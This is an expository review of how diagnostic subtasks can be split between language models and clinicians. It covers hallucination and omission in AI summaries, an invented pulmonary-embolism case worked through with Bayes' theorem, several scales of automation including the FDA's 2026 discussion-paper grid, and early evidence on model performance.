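# Dividing Diagnostic Work Between AI Models and Clinicians: Levels of Automation, Verification and Oversight

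## The steps of a diagnosis and where a generative model can take part

A diagnosis is both the name clinicians give to a patient's health problem and the process of arriving at that name. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), written by a US expert committee on diagnostic error, gives a widely used description of this process as a cycle. A patient notices a problem and seeks care. Clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, which may be one condition or a list of candidates (a differential diagnosis). They then decide whether they know enough to stop. If they don't, they gather more information and repeat the process. Treatment can begin before the cycle ends, and the patient's response to it becomes further information.

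Generative AI models can now take part in most of this cycle. The most common kind, the large language model (LLM), produces free text in response to written instructions and documents, so one model can question a patient, condense a hospital record, propose diagnoses and draft the letter. It is therefore more useful to ask who should do each step than who should make the diagnosis as a whole. The committee adapted its cycle from a model of decision-making that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. Automation researchers use a similar breakdown in their scales of how much of each step a machine performs.

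### Eight subtasks

There is no agreed number of steps in a diagnosis. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes the DEER taxonomy, a tool for classifying diagnostic errors, which has seven stages from access to care to follow-up. For *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025) surveyed doctors and identified 22 tasks for a language model, though the list extends into treatment and aftercare. The eight subtasks below follow the National Academies' cycle, with a row added for summarising the record because a language model can do this separately from the rest.

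| Subtask | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | The patient's answers, sometimes a relative's | An account of symptoms, past illness, medicines, family and social circumstances |
| Summarising the record | Earlier notes, letters and results | A short account of what matters now |
| Examining the patient | The patient's body and behaviour | Physical signs, present or absent |
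| Choosing tests | The history, the signs and the conditions under suspicion | An order for a blood test, a scan or a specialist's opinion |
| Interpreting results | The result, and how likely each condition was beforehand | Revised probabilities |
| Listing and ranking possible diagnoses | Findings from the history, record, examination and tests | A differential diagnosis, in order |
| Deciding when the evidence suffices | The ranked list, and the harms of testing, treating and waiting | A decision to stop or to continue |
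| Recording and explaining the conclusion | The conclusion, its reasons and its uncertainty | A note for colleagues and an explanation for the patient |

Mistakes in the history are hard to recover from because the history directs the examination and the choice of tests. If nobody asks about a symptom, nothing later in the process shows that the question was missed. A model can conduct the interview or turn a clinician's interview into a note.

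A summary has a similar influence over later steps because clinicians who are short of time may read it instead of the record. It also has to leave things out. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarized emergency notes with a median length of about 800 words, and the median summary was 235 words long. If a fact is lost or changed in the summary, every step that depends on the summary is based on incomplete or incorrect information.

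A text model can contribute less to the physical examination than to any other step of a diagnosis. It can suggest what to look for and write up the findings, but a clinician has to examine the patient. If the clinician misses a sign, they may order tests that a careful examination would have made unnecessary, or leave the correct condition off the list of possible diagnoses.

The National Academies divide diagnostic testing into five phases, and the chemical or microscopic analysis in the middle is the least prone to error. Errors are more common in the first and last phases, when a clinician chooses the test and interprets the result for the patient. One survey they cite found that primary care clinicians were unsure which laboratory test to order in about 15% of diagnostic encounters. A language model can take part in both choosing tests and interpreting results. If the clinician or the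 model chooses the wrong test, even an accurate result will not answer the relevant clinical question.

Interpreting a result requires two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease in whom the test is positive. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease in whom it is negative. Neither figure gives the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease, because that also depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the two, and it is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

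odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for a negative one. The same arithmetic works for symptoms and facts from the patient's history. Clinicians who skip it make predictable mistakes, such as telling a low-risk patient that they have HIV because of a false positive screening test.

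Ranking the possible conditions draws on all the earlier steps, and a condition left off the list will probably never be tested for. *Prevalence and Causes of Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Patients* gives a rough idea of how much depends on this step. The study examined how faults at each stage of the process were associated with diagnostic errors in hospital patients under investigation for COVID-19. When all the faults were analyzed together, only faults of clinical assessment (broadly, the weighing of the findings) kept a significant association with error. Eliminating them would have removed an estimated 79% of errors, with a confidence interval from 56% to 102%, although a reduction above 100% is impossible. When the researchers left assessment out, faults in history, examination and testing became significant, with estimated reductions of between 20% and 37%. One would expect this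 pattern if early faults lead to errors by impairing the assessment, but an association in one group of patients cannot prove that they do.

A clinician can stop investigating before being certain of the diagnosis. According to the National Academies, the decision to start treatment depends on how sure the clinician is, the harms and benefits of treating, and the harms and benefits of investigating further, including the harm of delay. Stopping too early leaves any earlier mistakes uncorrected, but investigating for too long exposes the patient to the risks of further tests.

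The last step is to write the note and explain the diagnosis to the patient. A mistake here can mislead the patient even when the diagnosis is sound. The note then becomes part of the record, which the next clinician uses for the history and the next model uses for its summary.

### Generative models and fixed-output software

Diagnostic software existed long before language models, and much of it does one thing. A brief on diagnostic teams from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) gives two examples. IDx-DR examines images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and returns a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image. Another system flags CT scans that may show bleeding inside the skull, so that radiologists can read them sooner. The two systems leave very different amounts of work to the clinician, but each checks for one condition and has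 a small, fixed set of possible results.

Software that can give only a fixed set of answers is straightforward to test. An evaluator runs it on images with known diagnoses, counts the right and wrong answers, and calculates a sensitivity and specificity that cover every answer it can give.

No such pair of figures exists for a generative model's summary. The summary may contain thirty statements, each of which could be true or false, and it may omit something important. Changing the instructions also turns the same model to another subtask, where its earlier test results may not apply. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI for one group of eye diseases, likewise says that language models do a different job from image classifiers and fail in different ways, by fabricating facts, omitting uncertainty or citing sources that do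 not exist. The review also warns about combining the two, because a language model could turn a middling risk score from an image classifier into a confident recommendation.

### Hallucination, omission and fluent error

A *hallucination* is a statement in model output that neither the input nor the medical evidence supports. An *omission* is relevant information in the input that is missing from the output. Researchers define these terms differently, which affects their results.

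Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted any sentence in a note as a hallucination if the consultation transcript did not support it. They sorted hallucinations into fabrications, negations (which contradict what someone said), errors of context and errors of cause, and marked as "major" any that could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. Williams and colleagues used a narrower definition, keeping "hallucination" for material with no correct counterpart in the original note. They recorded an *inaccuracy* if the note contained the correct information but the summary got it wrong. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, used a broader definition that included any misleading medical content.

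Studies also count hallucinations in different units. Asgari and colleagues reported them in 1.47% of sentences, and Williams and colleagues in 42% of summaries. Both studies used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Much of the difference may come from the denominator, because the 1.47% amounts to 191 sentences in 450 notes, or roughly two for every five notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, but these mean little without the definition used for each figure.

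The wording of an error matters to clinicians as much as its category. A *fluent error* is a model error worded as clearly and confidently as correct output, so its style gives no warning. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes LLM output in general as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from expert writing. Most of the errors reported in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) were subtle inaccuracies or unsupported inferences, such as a wrong date in an otherwise sound account, and few were wholesale inventions. Williams and colleagues found one summary that described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker, a statement that would not look odd to a reader.

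### An invented patient

In an invented case, a 58-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness. A note in the record mentions a recent long flight. The department uses a language model to summarise records, and this patient's summary is well written and correct except for the words "no recent travel".

Asgari and colleagues would class the phrase as a major hallucination of the negation type. Williams and colleagues would call it an inaccuracy, since the right answer was in the source. Under either scheme, it does more harm than leaving travel out of the summary, because it makes the question seem settled when the clinician could otherwise have asked. It is not unusual for a model to write this kind of line. Some of the better-performing prompts that Asgari and colleagues tested included an instruction to report all important negations, such as "the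 patient has no fever", because clinicians need to know what is absent.

The flight matters because sitting for hours makes clots in the leg veins more likely. Such a clot can travel to the lungs and block an artery, which is the usual cause of pulmonary embolism. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism among the conditions that can cause serious harm if clinicians do not recognise and treat them early.

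The figures here, like the patient, are invented. Suppose the probability of embolism is 15% before anyone considers travel, and that 24% of people with an embolism have recently taken a long flight, against 6% of people whose symptoms have another cause. Treated as a test, a recent long flight has a sensitivity of 24% and a specificity of 94%. Learning that the patient has taken one multiplies the odds of embolism by 0.24/0.06 = 4, and learning that the patient has not multiplies them by 0.76/0.94, or about 0.81.

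| Possible diagnosis | Travel unknown | Recent long flight | "No recent travel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 40% | 28% | 41% |
| Pneumonia | 20% | 14% | 21% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15% | 41% | 12% |
| All other causes | 25% | 17% | 26% |

Embolism is at the top of the list with the true history but third among the named conditions with the false one, behind heart attack and pneumonia.

A careful clinician might still test for it at 12%, since the threshold for testing is low when a missed disease is this dangerous. But the error can still affect the decision after the test. Suppose the clinician orders a blood test for clots with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%. A negative result multiplies the odds of embolism by 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. If the department scans any patient whose remaining probability of embolism is above 2%, a negative result lowers a starting probability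 of 12% to 1.8%, and the clinician stops, but it lowers 41% only to 8.1%, and the patient gets a scan. In both cases, the laboratory made no mistake and the clinician followed the rule. Few clinicians do this arithmetic at the bedside, but the order of the list still affects what they ask next and how much a negative result reassures them.

The phrase "no recent travel" may also outlast the visit if someone copies it into the discharge note. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether one model's mistakes reappear in another's work. Using records from 300 hospital admissions, they had a model add a diagnosis that the record did not support, worded as an open possibility, and then had other models summarise the stay. The main model they tested repeated the false diagnosis in its summary in 25% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the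 patient's real condition, and in 16% when it does not. Standard quality scores showed no detectable change. The edits were artificial, the models were open-weight ones that the researchers could run locally, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of the additions judged only 14 to be real errors of the intended kind. The study also covered diagnoses that a model adds, not risk factors that a model records as absent. Still, "no recent travel" has no hedge that might prompt a reader to check it, so it seems at least as likely to be repeated in later notes.

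### Verification and oversight

*Verification* means checking a particular model output against the patient, the record or the medical evidence before anyone relies on it. For the 58-year-old, searching the notes for travel or asking about it would take a minute. The National Academies use a similar term, "diagnostic verification", to mean checking that the leading diagnosis explains the patient's signs and symptoms and fits their physiology and risk factors. That check could easily miss the mistake here, because a heart attack fits the patient described in the summary quite well. The mistake is in the summary's facts, so finding it requires comparing them with their source.

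*Oversight* is the wider arrangement, including audit and monitoring, that lets people notice, correct and stop a model's errors. A hospital might compare fifty summaries a month with the underlying records, find repeated false negatives about travel or smoking, and then rewrite the model's instructions or withdraw the model. This would help later patients, but it would help the 58-year-old only if the audit reached that summary in time. If a clinician corrects the line but tells nobody, that patient is protected but the model can still make the same error for others.

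Verification takes time, and a clinician who reads the whole record to check the summary loses most of the benefit of having one. Clinicians may also skip the check without deciding to, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

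## Scales of automation and what each one measures

Two hospitals can both say they use AI with a clinician in charge and mean different things. In one, the clinician sees the patient, reads the record and then asks a model for a second opinion. In the other, a model interviews the patient and summarizes the record, and the clinician starts from the model's account. Automation bias can cause harm in both, but at different steps. Scales of automation describe such differences. Engineers developed the first scales for machinery, and medical researchers, a professional association and a regulator have since produced versions for medicine. These scales measure different things, so the same system can rank near the bottom of one and fairly high on another.

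### Ten levels for one decision

In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were working on underwater robots. An operator at the surface controlled each robot over a slow link, so its computer had to do some things alone. They wanted a way to describe how much the computer did. Their 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Later authors mostly quote a shorter wording from 2000, which the middle column below paraphrases. The right-hand column applies the levels to an invented case, an order for a CT scan.

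| Level | What the computer does | Ordering a scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clinician decides alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The software lists every suitable test |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes a CT scan |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | It sends the order once the clinician clicks "yes" |
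| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto | It sends the order in ten minutes unless the clinician cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It orders the scan and notifies the clinician |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | The clinician finds out by looking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it decides to | The software chooses which orders to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The clinician has no part in the order |

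Up to level 4, the software can influence the choice of test but cannot order one, and at level 5 it can order one with permission. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the clinician is told afterwards. A single number therefore combines several things, including how far the software narrows the choice, whether it needs consent and what it reports back.

The list also starts after somebody has gathered the facts, so a clinician who decides alone about the scan is at level 1 even if a model wrote everything the clinician has read about the patient.

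### A separate level for each function

Sheridan later helped to fix this. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided any system's work into four functions, modelled on the stages of human information processing. *Acquiring information* means sensing and registering data, including sorting or highlighting them. *Analysing information* means drawing inferences from the data, such as a prediction or an estimate of what is going on. *Selecting a decision* means choosing among possible actions, and *carrying it out* means performing the chosen one. Each function has its own level of automation, from low to high, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single rank. The ten levels of 1978 mainly describe how a decision is selected.

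The eight diagnostic subtasks fit the four functions reasonably well.

| Subtask | Function | What a high level of automation would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | Acquiring information | The model chooses the questions and records the answers |
| Summarising the record | Acquiring and analysing information | The model settles what the clinician reads |
| Examining the patient | Acquiring information | Sensors or robots replace the clinician's hands and eyes |
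| Choosing tests | Selecting a decision | The model picks the test without offering alternatives |
| Interpreting results | Analysing information | The model revises the probabilities |
| Listing and ranking possible diagnoses | Analysing information | The model produces the ranked list alone |
| Deciding when the evidence suffices | Selecting a decision | The model closes the investigation |
| Recording and explaining the conclusion | Carrying out the decision | The model files the note and informs the patient |

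Summarising falls under two functions because it involves both passing on facts and judging which of them matter. Ranking is also harder to classify than the table suggests. A ranked list of possible diseases is analysis because it is an inference about the patient's condition. But if a hospital has a fixed treatment for whichever disease is ranked first, the ranking in effect selects the treatment too.

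Parasuraman and his co-authors also advised that, when setting each level, designers should first consider the effects on the human, such as workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the machine's reliability and how serious a wrong outcome would be. In their worked example of air traffic control, they accepted high automation of acquiring and analysing information if the system proved reliable. For decisions that carried risk, they held that the computer should do no more than suggest an option.

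Applied to diagnosis, the advice favours having a model gather and condense information and a clinician make the decisions. Many hospitals now use language models in roughly this way. The apparent caution of this arrangement depends heavily on the proviso about reliability. The model that wrote "no recent travel" about the invented patient with chest pain made no decision and took no action, but its mistake could have ended the search for a clot.

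### Scales made for medicine

Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak (2020), in *Approaching Autonomy in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the car industry's levels for self-driving vehicles into five levels for medical AI, which they illustrated with a mammogram. At the lowest level, *data presentation*, the software highlights suspicious regions. At the next, *clinical decision support*, it gives a risk score that a clinician interprets. Under *conditional automation*, it recommends for or against a biopsy with a clinician always available as back-up, and under *high automation* it does so without that back-up. *Full automation* extends this to all populations and health systems. The levels also track liability, which stays with the clinician at the two lowest levels, depends on the case under conditional automation, and moves to the developer at the two highest.

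Festor and colleagues (2021) developed levels of autonomy for clinical decision systems in a paper on safety assurance, the work of showing that a system is acceptably safe. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, describe those levels as defining who acts and who bears responsibility. This is close to Bitterman's concern, although safety engineers need to settle these questions before an accident rather than afterwards in court.

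In *How Machine Learning Is Embedded to Support Clinician Decision Making* (2021), Lyell and colleagues examined 49 machine-learning devices that the US regulator had allowed onto the market by February 2020, and sorted them by how the device's work related to the clinician's. Twenty-three were *assistive* devices, whose work overlapped with the clinician's because the clinician still had to confirm or repeat it. Twelve supplied *autonomous information* that the clinician then used, such as a measurement of how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The other 14 made *autonomous decisions*, such as which brain scans a radiologist should read first.

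The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use to bill for their services. A code has to describe what the doctor did and what the machine did, so the AMA sorts software into three categories. *Assistive* software detects clinically relevant data without analysing them. *Augmentative* software analyses or measures the data and produces a clinically meaningful result. Both require a doctor to interpret the output and report on it. *Autonomous* software, such as the retinal screening system IDx-DR, interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. The AMA subdivides this category by what happens after the software reaches its conclusion. At one end of the range, the software offers options for a doctor to act on. At the other, it starts managing the patient unless a doctor objects.

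All four of these schemes came before hospitals had language models. Ye and colleagues designed a scheme for such models in October 2025 to match each permitted role to the evidence it requires. At L0 the model gives information but no personal advice, for example by answering "What is MRI?". At L1 it transforms and combines information, for example by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At L2 it supports decisions. At L3 it acts as an agent under supervision, for example by assembling earlier results, drafting an order and queuing it for a clinician's signature. Evaluators of an L0 or L1 tool mainly check whether its statements are faithful to their sources. At L2 they also check the model's reasoning and whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and L3 adds a check that it uses other software safely.

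Ye and colleagues add that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the ones below it. In their L2 example, a model is asked, "Given the summary, is MRI appropriate?" It can reason soundly and still answer wrongly because the summary is false. An evaluator who supplied only accurate summaries would never observe this kind of error.

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) proposed a newer scale that extends to higher levels of automation in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a review of AI agents for medical imaging. The scale has three levels. An assisted agent answers requests, and a clinician confirms everything. A cooperative agent breaks up a task, uses other software and presents a finished result for review. A fully autonomous agent runs the workflow from checking the image to scheduling follow-up, and calls a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues judged that no current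 system fully reached the autonomous level.

| Scale | Question behind it | Positions, from low to high |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | How much of one decision does the computer make and carry out? | Ten levels |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | How much of each function does the machine perform? | A separate range for each of four functions |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Can the system do without a clinician as back-up, and who is liable? | Data presentation, decision support, conditional, high and full automation |
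| Festor and colleagues | Who acts, and who bears responsibility? | Rising levels of autonomy |
| Lyell and colleagues | Does the device's work overlap with the clinician's, feed into it or settle the task? | Assistive, autonomous information, autonomous decision |
| AMA | What did the machine contribute to a billable service? | Assistive, augmentative, autonomous |
| Ye and colleagues | What may the language model do, and what evidence does that require? | L0 to L3 |
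| Zhu and colleagues | How much of a workflow does the agent run before a clinician steps in? | Assisted, cooperative, fully autonomous |

The scales share terms but define them differently. A device that measures heart function for a cardiologist is "autonomous" in Lyell's sense, because nobody repeats the measurement. The AMA would probably call it augmentative, because a doctor still has to interpret the number. Zhu and colleagues use the term "cooperative autonomy" when a clinician reviews every output before acting on it. A hospital can therefore learn little from the word "autonomous" in a product description unless it knows which definition the writer used.

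### The FDA's two axes

None of these scales measures how much harm a wrong output could do. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) released in August 2026, treats that harm as a separate axis. The paper is non-binding and invites comments, and the FDA left open whether current law would permit the ideas in it.

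Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels on the activity axis. The lowest is *non-directive information*, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. The next is *action-directing information*, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The top two are *action under a health professional's supervision* and *fully autonomous action*. Assigning a diagnosis counts as taking action, as does prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

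A device can be low on one axis and high on the other. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, places advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin, is high, although it is also only information. Devices that act also differ in risk. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that the FDA compared a device that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat with one that starts thrombolysis, the clot-dissolving treatment for some strokes. Thrombolysis can cause fatal bleeding, so using it by mistake is far more dangerous than giving a needless course of antibiotics.

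The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or more personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it continues. A patient might begin by asking what causes breathlessness and, ten messages later, receive what amounts to an instruction to stay at home. The agency is therefore considering whether to assess such tools over realistic conversations instead of single answers. For tools that tell people when to seek care, it counts errors in both directions, since needless visits also have costs.

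The user's ability to check the output also affects the rating. Patients may be less able than clinicians to spot a mistake, and generalists less able than specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this with the agency's existing policy on decision-support software, which depends partly on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The law firm cautions that the two frameworks do not correspond exactly.

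Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On her reading, the activity axis represents probability, because the more a device does alone, the less oversight there is and the more likely a wrong output is to cause harm. This works well for a device that prescribes or orders, but less well for one that supplies facts, because a clinician's chance of catching a wrong fact depends on whether the correct one is visible. The FDA has recognized this problem in one area. According to Mondaq, it is considering a higher place on the consequence axis for laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing, which don't tell anyone what to do but which users often cannot verify. A summary of a long record is somewhat similar, because checking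 it fully takes so much time.

Industry's main complaint is that manufacturers cannot tell from the grid where a product belongs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports having two axes but finds no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It also warns that with abrupt lines between categories, a small difference in description would bring a large difference in obligations, and companies would design around the line instead of the risk. The Chamber's members, who include device makers and model developers, would gain from lighter rules, but the difficulty it describes is real. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft a radiology report for a radiologist to review. If a draft names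 pneumonia, one manufacturer could call it information for the radiologist, and another could call it a diagnosis assigned under supervision.

Disagreement about how to classify a diagnosis predates the FDA's paper. In the 2000 model, concluding that a patient has pneumonia is an inference, and so part of information analysis. Lyell and colleagues used the same four functions but counted 29 of their 49 devices under decision selection, because those devices gave an answer to the clinical task. In the FDA's examples, assigning a diagnosis falls under action. The same diagnosis can therefore count as analysis, decision or action, and each classification suggests a different amount of supervision.

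The FDA's grid has larger gaps than the wording of its categories. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not help a developer determine whether a function is a medical device in the first place. The FDA also does not explain how much scrutiny each region would bring, or how the regions relate to its three existing device classes. The agency has more than 500 comments on the discussion paper to draw on, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

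### One system on four scales

Suppose a clinic uses a language model before each appointment to interview the patient by text message, read the patient's record and write a one-page summary. The summary contains no possible diagnoses or recommendations, and it enters the record only after a clinician reads and signs it. This system is hypothetical, but current models can do each part of its work.

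| Scale | Where the system falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bitterman and colleagues | Lowest of five levels | It presents data, and the clinician decides |
| Ye and colleagues | L1, second lowest of four | It restructures and combines information without advising |
| Lyell and colleagues | Assistive on paper, autonomous information in practice | The clinician approves the page but does not repeat the interview |
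| FDA grid | Lowest activity, possibly severe consequences | It directs nobody, but a missing fact can hide a dangerous disease |

The clinic's system ranks low on both Bitterman's levels and the L0 to L3 scale, but its interview fits poorly at L1. Ye and colleagues exclude the patient-specific reasoning required for diagnosis and test selection from that level, and an interviewer needs some of that reasoning to choose the next question. For example, a patient who mentions a swollen calf should get different questions from one who mentions a fever.

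Under Lyell's classes, a system's classification depends on what the clinician does. If the clinician goes through the history again with the patient, the system is assistive, because the two do overlapping work. If the clinician glances at the page and signs, the system has supplied autonomous information. The software and the signature are the same in both cases. A manufacturer filling in a form would naturally describe a clinician who repeats the history, but a busy clinician may only glance at the page.

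The disagreement arises because the four functions are automated to different degrees. Here, acquisition is highly automated, analysis is partly automated, and decision selection is not automated. A scale based mainly on decisions and actions will rate the level of automation as low. Yet the clinician decides from a page whose contents the model chose. Signing off the page guards against errors the clinician can see, such as a wrong age or a drug the patient obviously doesn't take, but offers little protection if the model never asked a relevant question.

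If the clinic adds the line "consider pulmonary embolism" to the summary, the system moves up to decision support under Bitterman's scheme and to L2 under Ye's, and the FDA might treat it as directing action. Yet for the invented patient with chest pain, this higher-ranked version could well be safer than the one that omits the flight and suggests nothing, because the added line would prompt the clinician to ask about travel.

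### Whether levels mislead

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) objected to thinking in levels of automation, because new machinery changes the job it is added to. It creates tasks, such as setting the machine up and working out what it is doing, and it takes away experience that people relied on for the tasks they keep. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers once used to divide tasks. Both these lists and levels of automation assume that a job is a fixed amount of work, some of which can move from human to machine while the rest stays the same. Dekker and Woods called this an illusion. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together, instead of who should do which tasks.

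When the clinic's system interviews the patient, the clinician still makes the diagnosis on any of the scales. But the clinician has not heard the patient hesitate over a question about alcohol, and now has to judge a history taken by the system. Reviewing a history is a different skill from taking one, and none of the scales' levels reflects the need for it. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024) reports a plainer example from an intensive-care nurse, who had less time for patients because staff still had to do the monitoring that AI had supposedly taken over.

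David Kaber (2018) replied to this line of criticism in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*. He conceded, among other things, that the frameworks rest on untested presumptions and describe systems better than they predict how people will perform with them. He still thought them useful to designers, who have to choose among arrangements before there is anything to observe and need a way to state the options. It is hard to see how a team could discuss coordination without first saying which party does what.

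Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* to test whether the level of automation predicts performance. More automation went with better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed. This decline was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. The result supports the idea that position on a scale matters, and it agrees with the old advice to automate early functions more freely than late ones. However, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator.

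Neither result settles the question for language models. In many laboratory tasks the operator can still see the raw data when the automation fails, but a clinician who reads only a summary cannot. The boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found could therefore lie earlier when the machine also writes the evidence. Dekker and Woods's objection is most persuasive against rating automation with a single number. It applies less to a profile that rates each function separately, particularly if the profile also states what the clinician can still see and check.

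### Tying the level to reliability and accountability

Bienefeld, Keller and Grote asked which level of automation suits which task. Their levels describe how humans and AI depend on each other. At level 1, AI cannot significantly improve human performance. At level 2, AI helps, but the task always needs humans. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but human input improves reliability. At level 4, AI works without human input, and people step in only when something goes wrong.

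The researchers observed 30 morning shifts in intensive care and identified six core tasks. They then asked 19 data scientists about these tasks in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reconsider. After three rounds, agreement was above 70% on every task. The researchers also interviewed 25 doctors and 36 nurses about the same work.

| Task | Level the data scientists preferred | Agreement in the last round | Should AI be used at all? |
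|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% yes |
| Documenting | 3 | 90.1% | 100% yes |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% yes |
| Prescribing | 2 | 90.1% | 92% yes |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 90.1% | 53% yes |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 100% no |

The panel disagreed about diagnosis. Nearly all the data scientists thought AI could assist with it, but 47% thought it should not, citing bias, a lack of transparency and the threat to doctors' sense of their role. The clinicians did not share that last worry and welcomed help with diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision. They were more concerned that software would treat every patient by the same standard. They wanted more automation in monitoring and documentation, because a system that needs constant supervision saves no time.

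Bienefeld and colleagues used these answers and earlier research to draw a flowchart for hospital managers and policymakers. If the AI is almost perfectly reliable and raises no ethical or social concerns, they advise level 4. If it is less reliable, they advise level 2 or 3, provided that clinicians can interpret its output or that accountability for the outcome moves away from them. If the system is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable, they advise the hospital to stay at level 1 or not use it, reasoning that nobody should answer for a system they can neither understand nor control.

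That is a fair principle for employment and liability, but it protects patients less well. Under the flowchart, a hospital could keep an unreliable and opaque system at level 2 or 3 by making the manufacturer liable for it. This would protect the clinician from a lawsuit without reducing the patient's risk of a wrong diagnosis. The threshold for level 4 is also loose, because Bienefeld and colleagues describe it both as "near perfect" reliability and as human-level or above, which are very different standards in diagnosis.

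The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest, since it collected opinions about what would work and did not test any system. In the answers about levels, one dissenting expert counts as 9.1%, which fits a panel of 11, not the reported 19. The experts who unanimously rejected AI in patient interaction were picturing critically ill people who need human comfort. Applying their answer to the clinic's text-message interview would rule out the half of the system that every medical scale above ranks as low or barely covers.

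## How well models perform each diagnostic subtask

The advice to automate information gathering and leave decisions to people assumes that machines gather information well. Researchers know much less about how well language models do this than about how often they name the right disease from facts someone else has collected. The results below are for models working alone, with no clinician correcting their answers before scoring.

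### Taking the history

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to judge what might be wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method and mostly relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

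When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

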